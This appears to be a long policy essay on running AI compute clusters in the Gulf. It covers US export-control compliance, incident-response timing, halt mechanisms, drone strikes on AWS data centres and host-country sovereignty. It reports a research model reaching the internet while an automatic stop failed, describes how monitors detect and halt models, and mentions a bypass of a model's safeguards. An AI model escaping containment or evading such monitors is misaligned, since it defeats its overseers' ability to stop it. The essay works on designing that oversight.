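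Holland & Knight thinks the required checks go beyond finding the ultimate parent, because they cover control as well as ownership. The BIS rule is meant to stop companies from avoiding the restrictions through restructurings or spin-offs, according to National Law Review. For example, a Chinese group might sell 60% of its Singaporean affiliate to local investors but keep the right to appoint the affiliate's managers, and a company register might show only the sale.

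The main exception is for commercial recommender systems, such as software that ranks products in an online shop. It doesn't cover systems that generate text, images, video or software, and the supplier must file a report with BIS. Katten noted that the rule's introduction seems to contradict the exception by requiring some operators of recommender systems to get a licence after 90 days.

### Existing contracts and the 90-day deadline

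Data centres that already provided a "significant volume" of computing to restricted companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, and applying by then isn't enough. If they continue without one, they may face restrictions on future chips. The rule does not define "significant volume", though A&O Shearman thinks it may be reasonable to assume the term includes anything above 12 million TPP.

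BIS also says some of this business was already illegal. A 2023 rule required a licence for chips "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. BIS now interprets this to include cases where such a company bought the chips or remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing. It asks companies that broke the rule to report themselves.

This interpretation can cover sites far below the new threshold. For example, a restricted company that used 300 of the 500 H100s at a small data centre would have less than 5 million TPP but 60% of the site's capacity.

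Morrison Foerster called BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable". Operators could reasonably have believed that the 2023 rule covered only physical deliveries, since it didn't expressly mention remote computing. An operator that reports itself may get more lenient treatment, but would also accept an interpretation that a court might reject. Katten advises companies to consult a lawyer before reporting.

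### The five added countries

The November rule also requires a licence for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because US officials think companies there are more likely than usual to divert them. BIS reviews each application individually, considering the country's export controls and its cooperation with American investigators.

Recipients are exempt if they or their ultimate parents are headquartered in the United States, but the exporter must file monthly reports. If the cloud company sent 2,000 processors to its Malaysian subsidiary in March 2027, it would have to report the shipment by 1 April. The report would list the parties and their ultimate parents, any other end users, the destination, the date, the number of processors, and the product's name, classification and TPP.

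A Malaysian company would need a licence for processors that an American company could order for the same building without one. The headquarters test favours American companies because the US government can investigate and punish them more easily. But the test is a poor measure of what happens on site, since both companies might employ the same contractors to guard and repair the machines.

The exemption doesn't depend on where the compliance team works. The laboratory could move that team to Malaysia and remain an American company. But if its chief executive and most of its senior managers also moved, officials might question whether its headquarters was still in California.

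### The same arrangement with a Chinese headquarters

Chinese companies have used the division of labour that the Californian laboratory proposes, with their engineers in China and a local operator in Southeast Asia running the building and the chips. As US restrictions tightened in the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips, according to National Law Review. The article attributes much of the growth in imports to data centres serving customers in China, and says some of it was probably due to smuggling.

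The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives. Their employer had rented about 300 servers there to train an AI model. If each server held eight H100s, the company had about 38 million TPP, more than three times the threshold that BIS later set.

BIS (2026) said the November rule was meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions. But when an American laboratory directs a foreign cluster from the United States, US officials generally see the laboratory's involvement as a safeguard.

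The two positions are consistent if the purpose is to decide who benefits from the chips. In both cases, the company that chooses the training data and receives the finished weights gets most of the benefit, wherever the machines are. Moving the Chinese engineers to Malaysia would make no difference under the rule, because their company's ultimate parent would still be in China.

The US government does not oppose all Chinese use of these chips. In January 2026 it relaxed its policy on sales to China of certain less powerful chips, which it now reviews case by case (BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026)). The November rule does not cover computing that Chinese companies rent inside the United States, because chips that stay there have not been exported. The government's main concern seems to be large amounts of computing that it has not approved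 and cannot easily cut off.

The Chinese example supports the argument that a company can direct training from thousands of kilometres away, but it also shows how little security a remote tenant has. BIS can give the operator in Malaysia a strong reason to end the lease by threatening it with the loss of future chips, without having to reach the engineers in Beijing.

### The case for a compliance team at home

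The Californian laboratory wants one team at home to approve every user and check every licence. This team would know the American rules best, and it would need that knowledge. The cloud company would have to notice that a customer in Singapore had a Chinese parent company, add up the customer's use at two sites and compare the total with a threshold that BIS introduced on the day it published the rule. Staff in a small Gulf office would probably see such a case too rarely to become good at handling it.

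The people who approve exports can also face severe penalties. Under US law, a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, and civil fines can reach twice the value of the transaction. Executives who may be held responsible for a shipment will want to decide whether it goes ahead.

A team in California would also be less exposed to pressure from customers in the country hosting the computing. For example, a compliance officer whose visa depended on the UAE government could find it difficult to refuse a request from G42.

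But much of the evidence is in the Gulf. Corporate records may be in Arabic, and a local lawyer may know that two apparently separate companies share an owner. Technicians see which crates arrive and which leave. If a site manager notices that a customer's engineers all work for a Chinese affiliate and tells nobody, the parent company may still be liable, because BIS can treat an employee's knowledge as the company's own.

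The laboratory's plan would make such failures likely if local staff only followed written instructions and had no duty to report suspicions. Its compliance team might know the rules but still apply them to an out-of-date list of users. Microsoft's digital escorts had a similar problem, since they had the authority to stop a command but didn't know enough to judge it.

Home staff can get some of these facts remotely. The control plane records which accounts use which processors, and staff can read the chips' serial numbers over the network. Neither source can confirm that the person using an account works for the company named on the contract. A missing serial number could mean that a processor has failed, been moved to a shelf or been sold.

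### Local inspectors who report to California

The laboratory and the cloud company could keep approvals in California and employ inspectors in the Gulf to collect evidence. The inspectors would compare deliveries with licences, count processors and check serial numbers. They would also visit local customers and show US officials around when the host state allowed it. BIS already has an export control officer in the UAE, but that officer can't check one company's records every day.

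Broken processors need particular attention, because a thief could label a working one as faulty and sell it. At the hypothetical fault rate used earlier for a cluster of 16,000 chips, two servers a day would need repair. If technicians replaced one processor in each, they would remove about 730 in a year, nearly enough H100s to reach the 12 million TPP threshold at another site. An inspector should see each removed processor before it is destroyed or returned, and someone in California should check whether the repair centre is in a country that requires a licence.

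The inspectors must report directly to the compliance team in California. If they reported to the site manager, they might have to accuse the person who set their pay. They should not work for the local company that owns the building either, since its guards and technicians are among the people they check. The cloud company could employ them itself and rotate them between countries so that they don't become too close to the staff at one site.

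Inspectors abroad would need some authority of their own. An inspector who sees unlicensed processors on a lorry can't wait ten hours for the team in California to start work. The inspector should be able to hold the shipment immediately, but only the California team should be able to release it or approve a new customer, because chips sent out by mistake could end up where nobody can recover them, while a mistaken hold might only delay a repair.

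Even if the function were divided, it would still depend on the host state. The Gulf government could refuse the inspectors visas, bar them from part of the site or prohibit them from sending customers' details abroad. If the cloud company could not give its chip supplier enough information as a result, the supplier would have to presume a prohibited use and stop shipping. The threat of losing shipments gives the host a reason to cooperate while it wants more chips, but it offers much less protection once the cluster is complete.

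The arrangement also depends on staff in California reading the inspectors' reports. If an inspector writes on Monday that a customer has a new Chinese owner, and the compliance team approves more capacity for that customer on Wednesday without opening the message, the company will have had the relevant fact in its own files at the time. The control plane should therefore block new capacity for any customer with an unresolved warning from an inspector, and only a named compliance officer should be able to lift the block.

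## Incident response when the machines are far away

The compliance team can usually take a day or two to check a customer. When a model starts behaving dangerously or a data hall catches fire, the people in charge may have only minutes. Incident response has five phases:

1. Detection: software or a person notices that something may be wrong.
2. Decision: someone with authority judges whether it is an incident and what to do.
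3. Containment: people or software limit the harm, for instance by carrying out a halt order.
4. Recovery: the company repairs the damage and restarts the work.
5. Review: the company works out what happened and changes its procedures.

*From Crisis to Control* (Neilon, 2024) describes a similar framework from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, for models already in public use. In the first stage, preparation, a company decides which events should trigger a response and writes down who does what. The framework also treats monitoring and analysis as one stage. Separating detection from decision helps at a distant cluster, because software in the Gulf may raise an alarm that only someone in California has the right to act on.

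When a model or an intruder misbehaves while the cluster works normally, the evidence is in the logs, which anyone with access can read from any country. But if there is a fire, a flood or an attack on the site, the logs may stop, and only people in the building or just outside it can see the damage.

### From alarm to halt at OpenAI

In August 2026, OpenAI described its procedure for handling a misbehaving model. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity every time it generates a token (a word or part of one). They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any reasoning they can see. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of this system surfacing a concern. An alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that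 the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, so staff can stop the model without first showing that it is dangerous. The procedure covers evaluations and reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards) whenever a sufficiently capable model can use tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the model activity it checks.

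OpenAI announced the procedure along with a two-week pause in some of its training, and paused again in September after a research model reached the internet. Infobae's *Todos piden un botón para apagar la IA* (2026) gives the times for 20 September, taken from OpenAI's technical report. The model received its first reply from outside at 9:50. The monitoring system issued its highest alert 12 minutes later, and a reviewer saw it at 10:05. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, "leading to confusion around whether it should have been stopped", according to OpenAI, quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. Staff stopped it by hand at 12:34, about two and a half hours after the reviewer saw the alert.

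Detection took 12 minutes, well within the target. Decision and containment took another 152 minutes, though under OpenAI's rule the run should have stopped by about 10:32.

OpenAI can now use Control Room to carry out such halts. The model stops producing output for a job within 35 seconds of the service receiving an instruction to stop it. The delay exists because the system briefly stores recent permissions to cope with the volume of requests, according to Raj, and OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero. Control Room speeds up containment, but it shortens the decision only if software is allowed to make it, and OpenAI is moving towards allowing that. The model that monitors each frontier training run can itself use Control Room to stop the job, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. On 2 September OpenAI had told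 31 members of Congress that it was working towards fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases, according to Goryachev's *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* (2026).

If every stage took as long as OpenAI allows, a dangerous job would run for 60 minutes and 35 seconds after the first sign of trouble. Carrying out the halt order would take about 1% of that time.

### An hour at the Gulf cluster

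Suppose the Californian laboratory adopts OpenAI's time limits. Its arrangement has an extra step, because the cloud company's administrators carry out its halt orders.

| Minute | What happens | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Monitoring software notices a model opening files that have nothing to do with its task | Gulf |
| 10 | After automated checks, the software sends an urgent alert | Gulf |
| 13 | The duty officer opens the alert and calls the researcher who designed the job | California |
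| 40 | The two still can't rule out a false alarm, so the duty officer gives a halt order | California |
| 52 | After calling back to check that the order is genuine and getting a colleague's approval, an administrator enters the command | Cloud company's US office |
| 53 | The model stops producing output | Gulf |
| 60 | The duty officer confirms that no other part of the job is still running | California |

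People take 49 of the 60 minutes and software takes 11. The distance adds almost no time, because a signal can travel from California to the Gulf and back in a fraction of a second. Moving the duty officer to the data centre would not help the researcher understand the logs any faster.

The laboratory could save most of the 12 minutes between minute 40 and minute 52 if the control plane accepted halt orders carrying the duty officer's digital signature without a callback. It could also have software begin containment automatically, because an intruder with a 10-gigabit link could copy a trillion-parameter model's weights before the duty officer gave the order. If the software limited the outgoing connection to 100 megabits per second at minute 10, copying the whole model would take almost two days. The software shouldn't need a person's permission to limit traffic, since a mistaken limit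 does little harm and is easy to lift.

Suppose the alert arrives at three in the morning in California and the duty officer has fallen asleep. By the time a deputy sees it at seven, the model has run for four more hours, even though all the equipment worked. The laboratory can pay for night shifts, but it also needs to decide what happens when nobody answers. OpenAI's rule of pausing when in doubt still depends on someone being there to pause. To cover the duty officer's absence, the laboratory would need software that halts the job 30 minutes after the alert unless an authorised person has marked it as false.

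Such a rule will sometimes stop harmless work. Infobae's article notes that an automatic brake also reacts to false alarms, while one that needs a person to trigger it is delayed until that person acts. At the rate of about $170,000 an hour derived earlier for the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, a needless three-hour stop once a month would cost about $6 million a year, or 0.4% of the cluster's yearly capital cost. The laboratory would also lose any work the job had done since its last checkpoint. These losses seem tolerable if they keep the response from depending on one person being awake.

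The cloud company's administrators might also receive the order and refuse to carry it out, because they suspect fraud or because the host state has ordered them to keep the run going. If the laboratory runs the service that grants permissions, it can withdraw the job's permission without asking them, provided the machines still run the software that checks for it. Otherwise someone has to switch the machines off. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, said in 2025 that software safeguards assume "you can pull the plug on the hardware", and argued for building kill switches into the hardware, according to TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*.

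The local company can cut the power, but it takes instructions from the cloud company and may not know the duty officer's name. The laboratory should have a contract that requires the cloud company to comply with a stop order before disputing it, and that lets the duty officer call the building's control room directly. Cutting the power should still be the last resort, because it erases the machines' memory, which may hold the best evidence of what the model or the intruder did.

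### When the link to California fails

If the connection breaks five minutes into the same incident, the alert never reaches the duty officer and no halt order can reach the Gulf. What happens next depends on how the engineers set up the system, months earlier, to handle a lost connection.

A cluster that stops when it loses contact needs regular permission from home to keep running. OpenAI's Control Room works this way. According to The Insider, the rule already applied to frontier research in November, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other work within days. Infobae reported a similar idea in Congress, where Senator John Kennedy compared his proposed shutdown law to the wrist cord on a jet ski, which automatically stops the engine if the rider falls off.

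In the example, a cluster of this kind would stop the model within about a minute, before anyone knew about the alarm. A cluster that can operate for up to 12 hours on a stored permission would keep the model running for the rest of the day unless software or staff in the Gulf could stop it.

When a cable fails, nothing else is wrong in nearly all cases, and it is then cheaper to keep the cluster running than to stop it. Twenty hours of faults in a year would cost a cluster that stops about $3.4 million. A single two-week break would cost $57 million, and the laboratory would start looking for ways around its rule that the cluster must stop.

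The host state might cut the cable on purpose, which favours having the cluster stop when the connection is lost. A cluster that carried on would give the host state time to try to take over the machines. Stopping would let the host state halt the run by cutting the cable, but it can already do that by switching off the electricity.

The laboratory can set different rules for different jobs. A model early in training mostly predicts the next word of stored text and has no tools to act with, so its training could reasonably continue for several hours without contact, with checkpoints saved along the way. An AI agent that writes and runs its own programs is more dangerous, and should stop as soon as its permission expires. OpenAI's procedure makes a similar distinction by requiring monitoring for training and tests that involve tools. In either case, only the AI work should stop. The cooling,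 fire alarms, door locks and logs have to keep working, and none should depend on a server in California.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

These precautions would help little if the building were on fire. The best evidence on such incidents comes from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, which had data centres in the UAE and Bahrain when Iran's war with the United States and Israel began in 2026.

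AWS groups its data centres into regions and divides each region into availability zones, which are physically separate sites that back one another up if one has a fire or loses power. Customers are responsible for any backups outside the region, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. The UAE region had three zones.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Israel and Gulf states that host American forces. At about 4:30 p.m. UAE time the next day, "objects" hit a data centre in one of AWS's UAE zones and started a fire, according to an AWS status update quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. The fire department shut off the power, including the generators, and AWS had to wait for permission to turn it back on.

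AWS later confirmed that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the UAE, and that another drone had landed near a facility in Bahrain and damaged it. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut the power, and the water used to fight the fires caused further damage. By 2 March two of the three UAE zones were badly impaired. The third worked normally, but some of its services suffered because they relied on the other two, according to an AWS update reproduced in Securiti's *Major Service Disruption*. Amazon had designed its main storage service in the region to survive the loss of one zone, according to DataFlowX, a technology vendor. Customers who had kept their copies in different zones of the same region could not recover as planned after losing two at once.

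AWS's estimates of the repair time grew with each update. On the first day it expected to restore connections to the damaged zone within several hours. The next day it said the work would take at least a day, and by 3 March it expected recovery to be "prolonged", as Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported. On 30 April it said recovery in the UAE would take several months, and its status page still listed 37 services there as disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026).

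The advice to customers was better than the estimates. On 2 March AWS told them to activate their disaster recovery plans and restore from remote backups in another region, ideally in Europe. It urged customers in Bahrain, where one zone had lost power, to copy important data to the United States, Europe or the Asia-Pacific region, depending on how much delay they could accept and where the law let them keep it. These instructions appear in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a copy of AWS's status updates.

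Customers who could move their systems recovered fairly quickly. According to the business news service EnterpriseAM, the ride-hailing company Careem and the food delivery company Talabat were soon working again, while the bank ADCB still had no app or contact centre. EnterpriseAM, which had also been an AWS customer in the region, moved its website abroad and restored the missing data by hand from its own computers.

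Drone attacks disrupted Amazon's Bahrain region again in late March, as Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026) reported, and the company again asked customers to leave. In April a second zone failed and the whole region went offline. Cruise missiles later struck the Bahrain site, and Iranian state media claimed it had been "destroyed", according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*.

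On 15 September AWS announced that it could not restore any data or resources that customers had kept only in its Bahrain region, and that in the UAE it had lost whatever customers had kept only in the first zone to be hit. It was still working on the other two UAE zones, including the one that had at first worked normally. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) reported that most customers in both countries had moved before the losses became permanent. AWS promised another update on the UAE in the coming months and one on Bahrain in early 2027.

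Customers in Bahrain had several weeks to act on the warning, because the region did not go offline until April. AWS said it had exhausted every option for restoring what they had not moved by then, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026). In the UAE, a company whose only copy of its data was in the first damaged zone may have been unable to move it, because the warning came after the fire department had cut the power.

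### What Amazon could do from abroad

AWS did not say where the staff managing the response were working. Staff could have made most of the decisions about software and customers from any country, but not the decisions about the buildings.

| Task | From abroad? | What it needed in the Gulf |
|---|---|---|
| Warning customers | Yes | Reliable reports of the damage |
| Moving a customer's work to another region | Yes, if the customer chose to | Nothing, if a backup existed elsewhere; otherwise disks that still had power and a connection |
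| Repairing storage and database software | Mostly | Enough working machines to run it |
| Cutting the power during a fire | No | The fire department |
| Turning the power back on | No | Official permission, and electricians who could enter safely |
| Replacing damaged equipment | Only ordering and paying for it | An inspection of the building, spare parts and technicians |

By 3 March, software repairs had allowed customers to save files in the UAE region and retrieve them again, but fully restoring older files depended on repairing the damaged site, according to Pingoru's copy of AWS's updates for that region. The same day, Red Hat, a software company with customers in the region, noted that AWS's management console was working again but most of the services underneath were still offline (Red Hat's *AWS Outage* (2026)). An administrator in Seattle could therefore log in but had few working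 services to manage.

The Californian laboratory would find it harder to move than Careem did, because a training run needs thousands of chips in one place and few companies keep that many idle on another continent. But it can save the model by copying checkpoints home. A checkpoint can be several times as large as the weights alone, but a 10-gigabit link could carry one of 14 terabytes in about three hours. If the laboratory then lost the whole building, it could resume from that morning's checkpoint once it found other chips.

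This conflicts with limiting outgoing traffic to prevent theft. The laboratory could resolve the conflict by reserving a fast, encrypted route that leads only to its own storage in the United States and keeping every other connection slow.

A company also needs to decide in advance who may order an evacuation. If the duty officer needs the board's approval to copy an unreleased model across a border, the power may fail before the approval arrives.

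### Spreading out the Abu Dhabi campus

The strikes led UAE officials to reconsider the Abu Dhabi campus, and they now expect to spread most of it across the country. According to Reuters, they were also considering drone and missile interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, extra backup power and cooling, and underground sites. The most sensitive data, such as the military's, might go inside mountains in the north. Reuters could not establish how close the authorities were to a final plan.

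Stargate UAE is staying near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked during the war. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named the cluster as a possible target and included a map. EnterpriseAM reported in October that Iranian officials had since renewed their threats against the region's data centres, and that fighting had continued in bursts without a lasting ceasefire.

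Spreading data centres out makes it less likely that one attack will destroy most of the country's computing. It would protect a single training run less, because the chips would still be in one building or a few neighbouring ones. The AWS zones were already at separate sites, and Iran disabled two of them almost at once. Backups in another part of the UAE would protect against a local fire, but a company worried about war needs a copy in another country.

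More sites also need more people, because each would require someone at every hour who knows the building, can meet the fire department and has the authority to shut the machines down. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a long-standing critic of building American AI data centres in the Gulf, told EnterpriseAM that there are many ways to harden a site but that they are expensive. Security analysts also suggested keeping spare parts nearby. Those would have helped AWS replace its wrecked equipment but not recover customers' lost data.

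OpenAI may still have time to settle who commands incident response at Stargate UAE. In September, Tom's Hardware cited a Wall Street Journal report that nobody had yet signed a lease for the space OpenAI was expected to take. Emergency powers are easier to write into a contract before the tenant's models are installed.

### Who should stop the cluster, and who should restart it

The Californian laboratory's plan puts staff in its home country in charge of nearly all incident response. That is sensible when a model misbehaves, because the people who designed a training job can tell a dangerous model from a badly written test much better than a technician who repairs servers. A home-country office that watches several clusters may also notice the same intruder at two of them, and the host state's police can't arrest the office's staff.

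OpenAI's slow response in September is weak evidence against home command. The reviewer saw the alert three minutes after it went out, and the delay came from uncertainty about whether to stop the run. A reviewer sitting next to the machines with the same instructions could have been just as uncertain.

Command from the home country works much less well in a fire. The firefighters in the UAE cut the power without waiting for Amazon, but the laboratory's own technicians are allowed to do so only to save a life. If the technicians smell burning plastic in an empty hall, they must phone California under their written instructions. The fire may spread to the next row of machines before someone there understands the problem.

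Local command would put a manager in the Gulf in charge of the whole response. That person could see the damage, speak to the authorities in Arabic and keep working after the cables failed. But a manager who understood buildings but not models would have to guess whether an alert about a model was false, much as Microsoft's escorts had to guess what they were typing. A local commander with the power to restart the cluster could also be forced to use it. And the commander might be gone, because a company may evacuate a site under attack. AWS said throughout the war that it was putting its staff's safety first.

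The laboratory could instead let people on site stop the work but allow only staff in California to restart it. Stopping a training run for three hours by mistake would cost about $510,000 and lose some work, whereas restarting a model that is still dangerous, or sending current into a wet building, could do irreversible harm. A restart is also much less urgent than a stop, so a 12-hour time difference would matter little. OpenAI paused for two weeks in August and about 11 days in September, and after the July incident it reviewed its jobs individually before letting them resume.

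If a shift leader on site can stop a run, the host state could abuse that power by ordering a halt to put pressure on the laboratory. But the state could also stop the run by cutting off the electricity at the substation. The laboratory can keep the added risk small by giving the shift leader an account that can only stop jobs. Police who forced the shift leader to log in could then stop the cluster, but could not read the files or restart the work.

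Shutting down the cluster would be more serious if it also served the public. The AWS outages disrupted some banking operations, and a shift leader who shut down everything because of one suspicious training job might cut off a hospital. The shift leader's account should therefore allow them to stop training jobs without stopping the service that answers users' questions.

Amazon's experience also shows that staff in California can't control the restart alone, since AWS could not restore power until the authorities allowed it. After physical damage, the laboratory would need the site manager and the fire department to confirm that the building was safe to switch on, and staff in California to decide what the machines could run.

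| Action | Who may take it | Who may reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down outgoing data | Monitoring software or the duty officer | The duty officer |
| Stop a training job | Monitoring software, the duty officer or the shift leader on site | Two named people in California |
| Cut power to the computers | The shift leader or the fire department | California, after the site manager and the authorities confirm that the building is safe |

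Under the laboratory's plan, compliance inspectors could already hold a shipment that only California could release, and this would give the shift leader a similar power over the machines. The technicians would need new instructions and a promise that nobody will punish them for an honest mistake, because a shift leader who expects to lose their job over a $510,000 false alarm will telephone California before acting.

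The laboratory should also test every way of stopping the cluster while it is running real jobs, including at night and with the link to California switched off. OpenAI discovered during an actual incident that its automatic stop didn't work. A planned ten-minute halt would cost the laboratory about $28,000.

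## The case for decisions taken in the host country

If people in the Gulf can stop the laboratory's cluster but only people in California can restart it, the laboratory is well protected against a dangerous model. But a local hospital that relies on the cluster every day has no protection against a shutdown from abroad, because nobody nearby can switch the service back on.

### What operational sovereignty means

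A country has operational sovereignty over a computing service if people there can keep it running and decide who has access to it, without permission or help from abroad. Cruzes contrasts this with legal sovereignty, which concerns jurisdiction, compliance and formal ownership. Cruzes also treats sovereignty as a matter of degree, since a country can control some parts of the technology and knowingly depend on foreigners for others.

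Data residency is a much weaker condition than local decision-making, because it only requires a company to store data inside the country. A local owner of the building has custody of the equipment and can cut the power, but can't run the service. Suppose a hospital in Munich keeps its records in a Frankfurt data centre owned by a German property company, while administrators in Seattle run the cloud service. If the administrators disable the hospital's account, the records stay in Frankfurt and the landlord still has the keys to the building, but the doctors can't open the records.

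Many governments have paid for local data centres in the name of digital sovereignty. Richardson and colleagues warned that local data centres don't guarantee sovereignty if foreign companies run them. They suggested that some governments might do better to spend the money on AI applications or worker training, or to work with the foreign operators to influence how they run the sites.

### The argument and its premises

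The argument for making decisions in the host state goes as follows:

1. Stopping a cluster harms the people who depend on it.
2. A company with its headquarters abroad, or that company's government, can stop the cluster.
3. Decision-makers in the host state would prevent the stoppage or make it less harmful.
4. The company should therefore place some of its decision functions in the host state.

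The case for taking decisions in the host country is much stronger for inference than for training, because more people depend on inference from moment to moment. If a cluster answers users' questions, a stoppage can interrupt work in thousands of offices within seconds. If it is training an unreleased model, nobody in the Gulf loses a service when the run stops, although a host state that helped pay for the run would lose what it had paid for.

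The conclusion also needs an unlisted assumption, that local control wouldn't cause more harm than it prevents. Companies and officials in the home state are most likely to dispute this.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The clearest evidence that a home state can stop an AI service abroad is a US government order of 12 June 2026. It required Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, though its other models kept working.

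The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, a White House official told Politico that officials had turned to export controls as a last resort, after hours of "begging" Anthropic to work with them. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply.

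Anthropic gave a different account of the danger in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), reporting that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could reproduce the one attack Fable 5 had demonstrated. The company still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and it blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in his letter lifting the controls that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Bove (2026) described the result as a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

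Many European politicians saw the order as proof that Washington could cut off their access to American AI. In *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, said the withdrawal had made the much-discussed American "kill switch" real. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, rejected that interpretation. American users lost the models too, and officials had reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw them voluntarily for everyone. Christakis thinks the order singled out foreigners because export controls, which apply to foreigners' access, were the strongest legal tool immediately available. No law offered as quick a way to stop Americans from using an American model at home.

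Christakis may well be right about the motive, but the case for deciding in the host country depends only on the home state's ability to stop the service, whether or not it is hostile. Christakis's account of the law suggests that Washington can cut off foreigners more easily than its own citizens.

Foreign customers also can't tell when it might happen again. The government never published the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identified a 2018 export control law as the order's most likely basis. That law lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence. The department had often used this power against particular buyers of chip technology in China, but never so broadly. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that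 the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent legal framework for using it.

The administration has since drawn up a framework under which companies give it early access to their most advanced models. The framework is officially voluntary, though the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only". The government had still not published the framework in mid-October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, on the legal website Lawfare.

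The location of the servers made no difference in June. The French council concluded that hosting computing in France might give the country some leverage in negotiations with Washington, but would not stop the United States from switching off American services.

### The prosecutor's email and Nayara Energy

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. Khan then lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Court staff said Microsoft had cancelled the address, as Quell (2025) reported in *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*.

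Microsoft disputes this. Its president, Brad Smith, said the company had neither ended nor suspended its services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Techzine reported that Microsoft stayed in contact with the court while Khan's account was being disconnected. The company later apologised to a UK parliamentary committee for an inaccuracy in its evidence about these contacts, but maintained that the court had decided who had access, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*.

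Both sides agree that Khan lost the account but disagree about who decided to disconnect it. If the court's staff are right, a foreign company cut off an official because of its own government's sanctions. If Microsoft is right, people in The Hague made the decision, presumably because they feared losing more than one account. In that case, the court already had a local decision-maker, but Khan still lost the account.

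*Life under sanctions*, a JusticeInfo article, describes the sanctions that the United States later imposed on several of the court's judges. One of them, Nicolas Guillou of France, can no longer use digital services developed in America, according to the French AI and Digital Council.

In July 2025 the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner about 49% owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft. Microsoft then cut off Nayara's access to email and other services because of the sanctions, which were neither Indian nor American law. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court on 28 July, arguing that it had paid for its licences, that neither Indian nor American law required the suspension, and that Microsoft had acted on its own interpretation of the sanctions. Microsoft said little in public except that it was discussing continued service with the EU. It restored the services within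 days, before the court had ruled.

Local managers might have made the most difference in the Nayara case. Microsoft does business in Europe and had reason to take EU sanctions seriously, but a manager in India with the authority to decide could have kept the accounts open while lawyers worked out whether the sanctions applied. But in the Anthropic case, a manager abroad would have had to defy a direct order from the company's own government.

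These cases show that a foreign company or government can cut off particular models and customers, but not that one has ever shut down a whole data centre in an allied country. The French council itself thought a large or lasting suspension of ordinary services, such as cloud hosting, was unlikely.

### How sovereign clouds divide the work

American cloud companies have responded to these fears with sovereign clouds, which they promise to run under local control. AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud in the German state of Brandenburg in January 2026. Microsoft announced a Sovereign Public Cloud for Europe in June 2025, after making commitments to European customers that April.

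| | AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Microsoft's European arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | EU residents working in the EU, and eventually only EU citizens | European staff control operations and access |
| Management | A German parent company with two managing directors, both EU citizens | A board of European nationals oversees data centre operations |
| Encryption keys | Customers can keep keys that AWS cannot use | Customers control encryption |
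| Software | Global teams develop it; European staff can use a copy of the source code | Microsoft develops it and promised to keep a backup of the code in Switzerland |
| Ultimate owner | Amazon, in the United States | Microsoft, in the United States |

According to AWS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, nobody outside the EU has operational control of its sovereign cloud. One German subsidiary employs the staff, another owns and operates the infrastructure, and a third holds the certificates that prove the service's identity. Customers in the EU sign their contracts with an Amazon company in Luxembourg. The cloud has separate accounts and billing, so an administrator of AWS's ordinary cloud can't use the same login there.

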